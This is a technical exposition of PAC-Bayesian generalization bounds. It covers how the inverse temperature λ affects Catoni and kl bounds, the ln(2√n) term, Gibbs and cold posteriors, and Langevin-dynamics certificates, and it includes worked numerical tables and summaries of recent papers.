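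The table below compares the remedies in the running example and in a small example with n = 30, a KL divergence of 1 nat and δ = 0.1. The gap is the total penalty added to the training loss.

| Method | Nats added, n = 60,000 | Gap | Nats added, n = 30 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ* after the fact (not proved) | 0 | 0.2042 | 0 | 0.235 |
| Grid 1, 2, …, n | 11.0 | 0.2044 | 3.4 | 0.348 |
| Geometric grid up to n, ratio 1.1 | 4.8 | 0.2044 | 3.6 | 0.362 |
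| Geometric grid up to n, ratio e | 2.5 | 0.2083 | 1.4 | 0.317 |
| Whole-number values of the KL divergence | 12.0 | 0.2044 | 4.4 | 0.358 |
| Normal average over λ (s = 10,000 and s = 10) | 4.6 | 0.2043 | 1.2 | 0.287 |
| Two values, λ = 35 and 80 | – | – | 0.7 | 0.260 |

With 60,000 examples, the choice of remedy hardly matters, and the only visible loss comes from rounding to the coarse grid. With 30 examples, the choice matters a great deal, and a fine grid is a bad idea because its extra values loosen the bound more than the reduced rounding tightens it.

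### One event for every λ

Catoni's bound also needs λ in advance, but the slightly weaker version from Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, mentioned earlier, holds for all λ together. It follows from the kl bound, because the binary kl is the largest value of Catoni's function over all λ. If the binary kl is at most b = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n, Catoni's function is therefore at most b for every λ, and the learner may pick λ afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q and every λ > 0 satisfy

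R(Q) ≤ (1 − exp(−λ r̂(Q)/n − b)) / (1 − e^(−λ/n)).

At the best λ this equals the inverted kl bound, which is 0.134 in the running example.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues then make the right-hand side linear. The curve 1 − e^(−x) lies below each of its tangents, so they replace it with a tangent and let the learner choose the point of contact after seeing the data too. With γ = 1/(1 − e^(−λ/n)) and c between 0 and 1,

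R(Q) ≤ cγ·ln(γ/(γ − 1))·r̂(Q) + cγ·b + γ·(1 − c + c·ln c).

At the best γ and c, this bound is still exactly as tight as the kl bound. In the running example, it is 2.06 × 0.02 + 1.02 × 0.0835 + 0.008 = 0.134. The two coefficients match the rates of change found earlier by varying the inputs of the kl bound slightly. Fixing c at 1 removes the last term, which simplifies the bound but loosens it to 0.143 in this example.

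When γ = 2 and c = 1, the new form and the one Thiemann and colleagues published both multiply b by 2. The new form multiplies the training loss by 1.39, while Thiemann's multiplies it by 2.

If a bound holds for all λ, a learner can alternate between finding the best posterior for a fixed λ and finding the best λ for that posterior. Seldin derives Thiemann's form for this purpose, since the inverted kl bound is awkward to minimise directly. No step raises the bound, but the procedure may stop short of its lowest value. Seldin warns that restricting the posterior to normal distributions can easily destroy the convexity that simplifies the minimisation.

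### What the ln(2√n) term is for

The kl bound needs no λ, but in exchange its numerator contains ln(2√n), which Catoni's bound doesn't have. Foong and colleagues cite a result of Germain and colleagues (2009) showing that deleting ln(2√n) from the kl bound gives the same number as minimising Catoni's bound over λ after seeing the data, without correcting for the search.

The term has shrunk over time. McAllester's 1999 bound, which also has no λ, has (5/2)·ln n + 8 in its numerator, or 35.5 nats for n = 60,000. Langford and Seeger's version had ln(2n), or 11.7 nats. Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004) reduced it to ln(2√n), or 6.2 nats, but left open why the term is there and whether it can be removed.

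The term comes from the average of e^(n·kl(r̂(h)‖R(h))) over samples, for one fixed predictor. Let the predictor's risk be p. It makes exactly k errors with probability C(n,k)·p^k·(1−p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of n. The exponential for that outcome is (k/n)^k·(1−k/n)^(n−k) divided by p^k·(1−p)^(n−k). When the two are multiplied, p cancels, and the average is

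the sum over k from 0 to n of C(n,k)·(k/n)^k·(1−k/n)^(n−k).

Each term is the probability that a coin with bias k/n lands heads exactly k times in n flips, which is of order 1/√n for most k. The n + 1 terms add up to about √(πn/2). Maurer proved that the sum is at most 2√n and, for 0–1 losses, at least √n. So as long as the proof uses the binary kl in the exponent, the logarithm of the sum can't fall below ½·ln n.

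Maurer's limit on the sum is slightly loose. For n = 30 the sum is about 7.55, and the limit is 10.95. In the earlier example of this size (training loss 0.02, KL divergence 1 nat, δ = 0.1), using the exact sum lowers the kl bound from 0.232 to 0.221, which is still well above the 0.161 it would be without the term.

At this sample size, Catoni's bound with a small grid is tighter than the kl bound. Choosing among λ = 15, 30, 60 and 120 adds ln 4, or 1.4 nats, to the complexity term, and the bound at λ = 60 is then 0.206. Fixing λ = 60 in advance would have given 0.161. Fixing it at 15, 30 or 120 would have given 0.288, 0.193 or 0.176 respectively, so with this bound, guessing too high is safer than guessing too low. With 60,000 examples, the ln(2√n) term in the kl bound makes almost no difference.

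### How tight the generic theorem can be

Foong and colleagues studied how much a better proof of the same kind could improve the bound. They showed that no convex function Δ in the generic theorem gives a tighter bound than the kl bound without its ln(2√n) term. The theorem's right-hand side is (KL(Q‖P) + ln(I/δ))/n, where I is an upper bound on the average of e^(nΔ) over samples.

They prove it with convex conjugates, but the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives a shorter route. Take n flips of a coin with bias p as the "prior" and n flips of a coin with bias q as the "posterior". The KL divergence between them is n·kl(q‖p). Let X be the fraction of heads. The formula says that

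ln E_p[ e^(nΔ(X, p)) ] ≥ n·E_q[ Δ(X, p) ] − n·kl(q‖p).

The left-hand side is at most ln I. Because Δ is convex and X has mean q under the second coin, E_q[Δ(X, p)] is at least Δ(q, p). Therefore

Δ(q, p) ≤ kl(q‖p) + (ln I)/n.

If a risk p satisfies kl(q‖p) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n, the inequality just derived gives Δ(q, p) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(I/δ))/n, so neither the shortened kl bound nor the generic bound rules out p. The upper limit on the risk from Δ is therefore never below the one from the shortened kl bound. With I held fixed, a larger Δ would rule out more risks, but wherever Δ exceeds the binary kl, ln I must be at least n times the excess.

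In practice, the learner must fix Δ before seeing the sample. The inequality holds on every sample, so it also holds on average. Therefore, no Δ fixed in advance can give a bound whose average is lower than that of the shortened kl bound, whatever the source, prior and learning algorithm.

Foong and colleagues suggest using this as a diagnostic. The gap between a learner's valid bound and the shortened kl bound is the most that changing Δ could improve the bound on average, so if the gap is small, there is little to gain from another Δ.

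They call the shortened formula the "conjectured" kl bound because nobody had proved that it holds with probability 1 − δ. The question of whether it does goes back to Langford's 2002 thesis. The bound does hold in two extreme cases. If the posterior equals the prior, the randomised predictor's loss on each example is a fixed quantity between 0 and 1, so the ordinary Chernoff bound applies with no extra term. If the posterior puts all its probability on one predictor from a countable list, a union bound that divides δ unequally among the predictors gives the same formula.

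For posteriors in between, Foong and colleagues asked whether some fixed Δ reaches the limit for every distribution of data sets. If one does, its bound must equal the shortened formula on almost every sample, and the conjecture is true.

Their evidence is numerical. They used a small neural network, designed to always be convex, as Δ and trained it to minimise the average ceiling at n = 30 and δ = 0.1.

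When the training loss and KL divergence were the same on every sample, the bound given by the learned Δ converged to the best of Catoni's bounds, as the theorem predicts. The learned Δ could look quite different from Catoni's function, so the best Δ isn't unique.

Foong and colleagues also tried the two mixtures of samples described earlier, one with similar training losses and KL divergences and one with divergences of 1 and 50 nats. In both, the average ceiling came close enough to the limit that they suspect some Δ attains it. In the second mixture, the learned function gave a lower average ceiling than even the kl bound. That mixture is an odd place to look for practical gains, though, because even the conjectured formula gives a ceiling of 0.98 on the samples with 50 nats.

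### Thirty examples and a test set

In the small-sample comparison with test-set bounds mentioned earlier, Foong and colleagues optimised every part of the learner so that the result wouldn't depend on one learning method. They generated 80,000 small classification problems, each with one-dimensional inputs and labels set by thresholding a random smooth curve. On these they trained neural networks that turn a data set of 30 or 60 points into a normal posterior over a classifier's weights. Another network produced the prior from 0 to 80% of the data. They trained a separate learner for each PAC-Bayesian bound and one for the test-set bounds, then compared the average certificates on 1,024 new problems at δ = 0.1.

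The kl bound was the loosest of the PAC-Bayesian bounds. Catoni's bound, the learned convex function and the conjectured formula gave nearly identical averages. This suggests that when a learner can tune λ beforehand on many related problems, a different Δ would barely tighten the bound. Most users have no such collection of problems, so a bound with no parameter to tune is more attractive to them than the result implies.

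With 40% of the data used for the prior, Catoni's bound and the learned function were slightly tighter than the Chernoff test-set bound at any split. The binomial tail test-set bound was the tightest, with 40% of the data used for training and 60% for testing. With 30 data points, that leaves 18 test examples. If the classifier makes no errors on them, both test-set bounds are 0.12. If it makes one error, the binomial tail bound is 0.20 and the Chernoff bound is 0.24.

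At the 40% split, however, the classifier with the best certificate had roughly twice the true risk of the PAC-Bayesian one. A user who needs a certificate to show a regulator would still prefer it, but the PAC-Bayesian classifier would be the better choice for making the fewest mistakes.

The experiment is limited evidence because the tasks are one-dimensional, the priors and posteriors are normal, and the comparison picks the best split without a union bound, to treat all the bounds alike. It does agree with an older result that Foong and colleagues cite. Langford (2005) found test-set bounds tighter than PAC-Bayesian ones on data sets of about 145 examples.

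### Later attempts

Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, announce bounds without the ln(2√n) term. DPI stands for the data-processing inequality, which says that applying the same operation to two distributions can't increase the divergence between them. The operation here is a yes-or-no question about a sample and a predictor: does the predictor violate the Chernoff bound on that sample? If the predictor comes from the prior, independently of the sample, the answer is yes with probability at most δ. The inequality then limits the probability of a yes when the predictor comes from the learner instead. Guan and colleagues use Rényi divergences, a family with an order α above 1, which give

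P(yes for the learner) ≤ ( δ·e^(D_α) )^((α−1)/α).

They apply this to the worst possible learner, one that always picks the predictor with the largest binary kl between training loss and risk. For a finite class whose smallest prior probability is P_min, the result as α grows without limit is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor h satisfies

kl(r̂(h)‖R(h)) ≤ ( ln(1/P_min) + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

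The bound from Guan and colleagues does remove the ln(2√n) term. In their experiment with 50 classifiers, a uniform prior and δ = 0.025, the right-hand side at n = 100 is 0.076, compared with 0.106 for the kl bound. But the union bound also gives 0.076, since, as they point out, their bound reduces to it for a uniform prior. For other priors the new bound is looser than the union bound, because P_min replaces P(h). If one of 50 predictors has half the prior and the other 49 share the rest equally, the complexity term for the favoured predictor is 0.7 nats in the union bound and 4.6 in the new one. In an infinite class P_min is zero and this form of the bound gives no guarantee. These bounds also cover only single predictors, so they don't settle the open question, which concerns posteriors spread over many.

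*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* sharpens the same technique. Proofs of this kind usually keep the probability of a yes and discard the contribution of a no to the divergence. Keeping both gives the best possible limit on the probability of a yes for a given divergence, and the paper finds that its bounds are usually tighter than those of a concurrent PAC-Bayesian paper with a similar approach. The standard statement hasn't changed, and *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026), from October, still gives the kl bound with the full ln(2√n).

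Foong and colleagues' second problem was to find a PAC-Bayesian bound that reduces to the binomial tail bound when the posterior equals the prior. They showed that the generic theorem can't give one. In *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*, Wu and Seldin (2022) partly solve the problem by splitting the risk into two parts. They compare each predictor with a reference classifier trained on other data. The difference between the two 0–1 losses is −1, 0 or 1, and a PAC-Bayesian inequality for three-valued variables bounds its average. The binomial tail bound then bounds the reference classifier's risk.

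If the posterior makes mostly the same mistakes as the reference, the difference is nearly always zero and easy to bound, and the sharper test-set bound applies to most of the risk. The total still includes a positive term for the difference, so even a posterior identical to the reference gets a slightly looser bound than a plain test set would give. According to Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, Jang and colleagues (2023) proved an even tighter bound with a coin-betting argument, but its form is little help in finding a good posterior.

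## How the inverse temperature changes the posterior itself

The previous section mostly kept the posterior fixed, but a learner who minimises the fixed-λ bound gets a different posterior for each λ.

### The posterior that minimises the bound

For a given λ, only the training loss r̂(Q) and the KL term KL(Q‖P)/λ depend on the posterior. The learner therefore has to minimise λ·r̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P). The solution is the Gibbs posterior, which reweights the prior by the training loss:

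G_λ(h) = P(h)·e^(−λ r̂(h)) / Z_λ, where Z_λ = E_P[ e^(−λ r̂(h)) ].

This is the tilted prior from the proof of the Donsker–Varadhan formula, with f = −λ r̂. The identity in that proof gives, for every Q,

λ·r̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖G_λ) − ln Z_λ.

The term ln Z_λ doesn't depend on Q, and KL(Q‖G_λ) is zero when Q = G_λ and positive otherwise, so G_λ is the only posterior that minimises the bound. Any other posterior Q raises the bound by KL(Q‖G_λ)/λ.

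The same identity shows that any posterior whose training loss is at most that of G_λ has a KL divergence at least as large as that of G_λ. The kl bound rises with both training loss and KL divergence, so its minimiser is also a Gibbs posterior, at some λ that depends on the data and may be infinite.

### From the prior to the best fit

At λ = 0, the Gibbs posterior equals the prior, because every predictor's prior weight is multiplied by e⁰ = 1. At λ = 1,000, a predictor gains a factor of e, about 2.7, over one whose training loss is 0.001 higher. At λ = 60,000, the factor is e⁶⁰. As λ grows without limit, the posterior approaches the prior restricted to the predictors with the lowest training loss. If these predictors have prior probability q, the KL divergence approaches ln(1/q), or grows without limit when q is zero.

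Training loss never rises along the way, and KL never falls. The slope of −ln Z_λ is r̂(G_λ), and the slope of r̂(G_λ) is minus the variance of the training loss under G_λ. Since KL(G_λ‖P) = −λ·r̂(G_λ) − ln Z_λ, the slope of the divergence is λ times the same variance. Integrating gives

KL(G_λ‖P) = the integral from 0 to λ of ( r̂(G_γ) − r̂(G_λ) ) dγ,

which is the area between the training-loss curve and its height at λ.

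The earlier example from Picard-Weibel and colleagues shows both movements. It has 500 training examples, two equally likely predictors with training errors of 0 and 0.5, and δ = 0.05.

| λ | Training loss | KL (nats) | Fixed-λ bound | kl bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.189 | 0.030 | 3.2 | 0.259 |
| 10 | 0.0033 | 0.653 | 0.37 | 0.025 |
| 100 | about 10⁻²² | 0.693 | 0.062 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻²¹⁸ | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.015 |

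At λ = 1 the fixed-λ bound is vacuous, mainly because the confidence term ln(20)/λ is 3.0. Between λ = 100 and λ = 1,000 the posterior hardly changes, but the fluctuation term λ/(8n) rises from 0.025 to 0.25 and the bound quadruples. The lowest fixed-λ bound is 0.061, at λ ≈ 121. The kl bound holds for all posteriors at once, so a learner can train at several values of λ and certify the posterior with the lowest kl bound, without a union bound over those values.

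### The smallest bound and the smallest risk

The λ that gives the smallest bound need not give the smallest true risk. In the two-predictor example, every λ above about 20 gives practically the same posterior, and hence practically the same risk, regardless of the value of the fixed-λ bound. In other problems, raising λ increases the true risk.

Suppose one predictor has a risk of 0.20 and a prior probability of 0.1. The rest of the prior is spread evenly over an astronomically large number of predictors, each with a risk of 0.35, whose mistakes are independent of one another. With 10,000 examples, some of these predictors fit the training data much better than the good one by luck. If the good predictor's training error equals its risk, it contributes 0.1·e^(−0.2λ) to Z_λ. The others contribute 0.9·(1 − 0.35(1 − e^(−λ/n)))ⁿ, by the same calculation that gives Catoni's bound. The good predictor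 has nearly all the posterior weight until λ reaches about 1.67n, and the lucky ones have most of it beyond that.

| λ | Training loss | KL (nats) | Fixed-λ bound | kl bound | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 651 | 0.200 | 2.3 | 0.216 | 0.219 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.200 | 2.3 | 0.326 | 0.219 | 0.20 |
| 20,000 | 0.068 | 2,246 | 0.430 | 0.351 | 0.35 |
| 50,000 | 0.004 | 4,091 | 0.710 | 0.351 | 0.35 |

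The training loss falls from 0.200 to 0.004 while the risk rises from 0.20 to 0.35. The kl bound rises with the risk because the KL divergence grows by a factor of about a thousand. The bound is almost exact for the bad posteriors and looser for the good one, so a tight bound doesn't necessarily mean that the posterior is good.

### Ordinary Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability that a predictor assigns to the observed labels. If the loss is the log-loss, −ln p(y|x,h), the likelihood is e^(−n r̂(h)), so the Gibbs posterior at λ = n is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. At λ = ωn it is the fractional posterior, which raises the likelihood to the power ω. At λ = 2n, for instance, each example counts twice.

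*Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (Pitas and Arbel, 2022) points out that the evidence lower bound, the usual objective of approximate Bayesian training, also corresponds to λ = n. That value has no special role in a PAC-Bayesian bound. The log-loss is unbounded, so the fluctuation term λ/(8n) doesn't apply to it, and the learner needs a bound for unbounded losses.

The 0–1 loss has a Bayesian reading too. Suppose a Bayesian assumes that each label equals h(x), except that chance flips it with probability η. The likelihood of h is then proportional to e^(−λ r̂(h)) with

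λ = n·ln((1 − η)/η).

Assuming 20% label noise gives λ = 1.39n, and assuming 10% gives 2.20n. In the example above, a Bayesian who assumes 20% noise finds the good predictor, while one who assumes 10% ends up with predictors that err 35% of the time. Underestimating the label noise has the same effect as setting λ too large.

### Noisy labels and the weight on the KL term

Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, work out how much damage this can do. Their learner picks the posterior that minimises

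n·H(r̂(Q)) + w·KL(Q‖P),

where H is the entropy of a coin flip and both terms are in bits. (They write λ for w, which acts roughly as the reciprocal of the λ used here.) The solution is again a Gibbs posterior, with

λ = (n/w)·ln((1 − r̂)/r̂),

where r̂ is the posterior's own training loss. At w = 1 this is the Bayesian formula with the noise level estimated from the training data, a procedure called empirical Bayes. It contains a feedback loop, since a lower training loss raises λ, and a higher λ lowers the training loss further. In the example with 10,000 examples, the good predictor costs H(0.2) = 0.722 bits per example. The predictors with no training errors at all have a prior share of about 0.65ⁿ, which costs 0.621 bits per example, so the learner prefers them.

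Zhu and colleagues assume that some posterior has risk L* and a KL divergence of at most 10, and derive the learner's worst-case risk as n grows. For w up to 1, the limit is 1 − 2^(−H(L*)/w), and for larger w they give an implicit formula. For L* = 0.20 the limits are as follows.

| KL weight w | Worst-case risk in the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.21 |

No fixed weight brings the worst-case risk down to 0.20, however much data the learner has. The weight has to grow with n, but more slowly than n/ln n. The best choice is about √(n/(KL + ln n)), where KL is the divergence of the good posterior, and the excess risk shrinks roughly like 1/√n. If the weight grows faster than n, the learner underfits and the worst-case risk returns to one half. For a training loss well away from 0 and one half, a weight of order √n corresponds to λ of order √n, apart from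 logarithmic factors. In the fixed-λ bound, λ* also grows like √n when the KL divergence is constant.

These are worst cases, with a source and a prior constructed to mislead the learner, so a learner with w = 1 may do well on a particular problem. The lower limits also apply to a fully Bayesian learner that averages over the noise level with any fixed prior. It is not known whether such a learner does as well as the upper limits suggest.

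### When λ can grow in proportion to n

The 1/√n rate allows for losses that remain noisy even for nearly optimal predictors. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, assume instead that, for each predictor, the variance of the difference between its loss and the best predictor's is at most about L times the excess risk, for some constant L. They show that this holds for squared loss with bounded predictions and well-behaved noise. With λ = ωn for a small enough constant ω, the average excess risk of the Gibbs posterior is then at most

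2/((1 − ωL/2)·ωn) × ( c·ln n + ln(2/δ) + a constant ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor in front is smallest at ω = 1/L, where it is 4L/n, so the excess risk shrinks like ln n/n. For predictions and noise of size 1, their value of L is 36, which corresponds to λ = n/36.

The share of the prior with excess risk below ε shrinks roughly like ε^c as ε decreases. If the data constrain all d weights, c is d/2. It can be much smaller in models where many weight settings compute the same function. Wang and Yang call c the real log canonical threshold, a term from singular learning theory, which studies such models with algebraic geometry.

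One of their applications is filling in the missing entries of a matrix. A matrix with 1,000 rows, 20 columns and rank 2, written as a product of two factors of width 10, has 10,200 weights. Their formula gives c = 1,090, compared with d/2 = 5,100. This saving is hard to turn into a certificate because their limit on the constant grows like the squared width times the sum of the matrix dimensions. That product is 102,000 here, before a further logarithmic factor, while c·ln n is about 15,000 at a million observations.

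### Cold posteriors

In Bayesian deep learning, practitioners usually quote the temperature T = n/λ, so T = 1 gives the Bayesian posterior and a "cold" posterior has T below 1. In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues reported that neural networks often predict better with cold posteriors than with the Bayesian one. This seems to conflict with the result of Zhu and colleagues that λ should stay well below n. But *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) notes that Bayes' rule is optimal only if the model is correct. Benchmark images also have much cleaner labels than the noisy sources in the worst-case analysis, which probably makes a large λ less dangerous on those benchmarks.

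Pitas and Arbel tested whether a PAC-Bayesian bound predicts the effect. They trained small networks on three regression datasets and a convolutional network on MNIST, then placed normal posteriors around the trained weights. The prior had the same centre, so λ changed only the width of the posterior. In all four cases the test log-loss fell as λ rose above n, until the network was almost deterministic, and the bound closely tracked it. This is weak evidence that the bound explains the effect, since both curves mostly fall and they rescaled both before comparing them. Their bound also contains a term that depends on the unknown source, which they estimated from extra data without bounding the error of the estimate.

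Others have attributed the cold posterior effect to the prior, the labels or the approximations used to compute the posterior. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven approximation methods and four families of priors on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. Changing the prior family made little difference, while changing the approximation method mattered much more. Methods that treat the weights as independent and normally distributed showed a strong cold posterior effect. Sets of networks that repel one another in weight space had nearly the same accuracy at every temperature, often matching or beating ordinary training.

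Part of the benefit of a large λ seems to come from correcting a poor approximation. Cheng and colleagues cite work showing that approximations with independent weights can make predictions too uncertain, which cooling partly offsets. They ran each setting only three times, tuned for accuracy, and used only simple priors with fixed parameters. They also cooled the prior together with the likelihood, so their temperature changes the prior as well as λ. For a normal prior with variance σ², cooling to T = 0.01 is the same as setting λ = 100n and shrinking the prior variance to 0.01σ².

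### What a Gaussian posterior gives up

The Gibbs posterior has no convenient formula for a neural network, so most certificates use a normal distribution with independent weights instead. Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023) estimated how much tightness this loses in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*. They sampled from the Gibbs posterior at λ = n, with a bounded cross-entropy loss in the exponent, for small fully connected networks on MNIST. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws these samples by simulating a particle that moves through weight space. They estimated the KL divergence from the area formula, by sampling at a series of smaller λ values and adding up the training losses. The table gives results for 60,000 examples and a prior chosen without data.

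| Task and posterior | Training error | Test error | KL (nats) | kl bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digit, Gaussian | 0.096 | 0.093 | 630 | 0.164 |
| Odd or even digit, Gibbs | 0.040 | 0.042 | 1,170 | 0.108 |
| Ten digits, Gaussian | 0.124 | 0.120 | 1,176 | 0.207 |
| Ten digits, Gibbs | 0.065 | 0.069 | 2,004 | 0.176 |

The Gibbs posterior has a KL divergence nearly twice as large, but it fits the data so much better that the bound is lower. With half the data on the ten-digit task, the bound improved only from 0.230 to 0.225. These figures are estimates, because successive Monte Carlo samples aren't independent and nobody can fully verify that the chains have converged. A more cautious calculation by Ujváry and colleagues gives 0.118 and 0.188 for the two Gibbs posteriors in the table, still below the Gaussian certificates. Part of the gap may come from a failure to find the best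 Gaussian.

### Training with noise at a fixed temperature

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with random noise added at each moment, and λ sets how small the noise is. With a small pull towards zero that matches the prior, the distribution of the weights settles into the Gibbs posterior if training runs long enough. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, showed that a learner doesn't have to wait for this. Let Q_t be the distribution of the weights at time t, starting from Q₀ = P. By a version of the second law of thermodynamics, KL(Q_t‖G_λ) never exceeds its starting value KL(P‖G_λ). Applying the identity from the start of this section to both divergences cancels ln Z_λ and leaves

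KL(Q_t‖P) ≤ λ·( r̂(P) − r̂(Q_t) ).

The KL divergence is at most λ times the drop in training loss, whatever the number of weights or the length of training. Harel and colleagues discard r̂(Q_t) and bound the gap between training and test error by √((λ·r̂(P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). If the training loss is a surrogate that starts at about 0.69 on average, as it does for a two-class network that guesses, this bound is 0.59 at λ = n and 0.19 at λ = n/10. In small experiments, they found noise levels that gave non-vacuous bounds on binary versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They stress that more noise narrows the gap but need not lower the test error, because it can raise the training error.

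A bound that depends only on λ and the starting loss is the same for true and random labels. Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, observes that a bound can therefore be informative at λ above n only if it depends on the data. The area formula does depend on the data. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* reports experiments on 8,000 MNIST images in two classes, with λ up to 64,000. With true labels, the training error fell from 0.5 to 0.17 by λ = 500. With random labels, it fell much more slowly, though it still reached about 0.1 or less by λ = 64,000. The slower fall gives a larger area and so a larger KL divergence.

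With a prior chosen without data, the bounds for ten-class MNIST were 0.247 for a fully connected network and 0.203 for a convolutional one, against test errors of 0.034 and 0.018. The lowest certificates of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues for the same architectures, also with priors chosen without data, were 0.316 and 0.217. But the newer figures aren't guarantees. Practical Langevin training only approximates the Gibbs posterior, so the experiments rescaled the area by a factor that makes the bound for random labels match their known error rate. Using the same factor for true labels assumes that the approximation distorts the areas for random and true labels in the same proportion.
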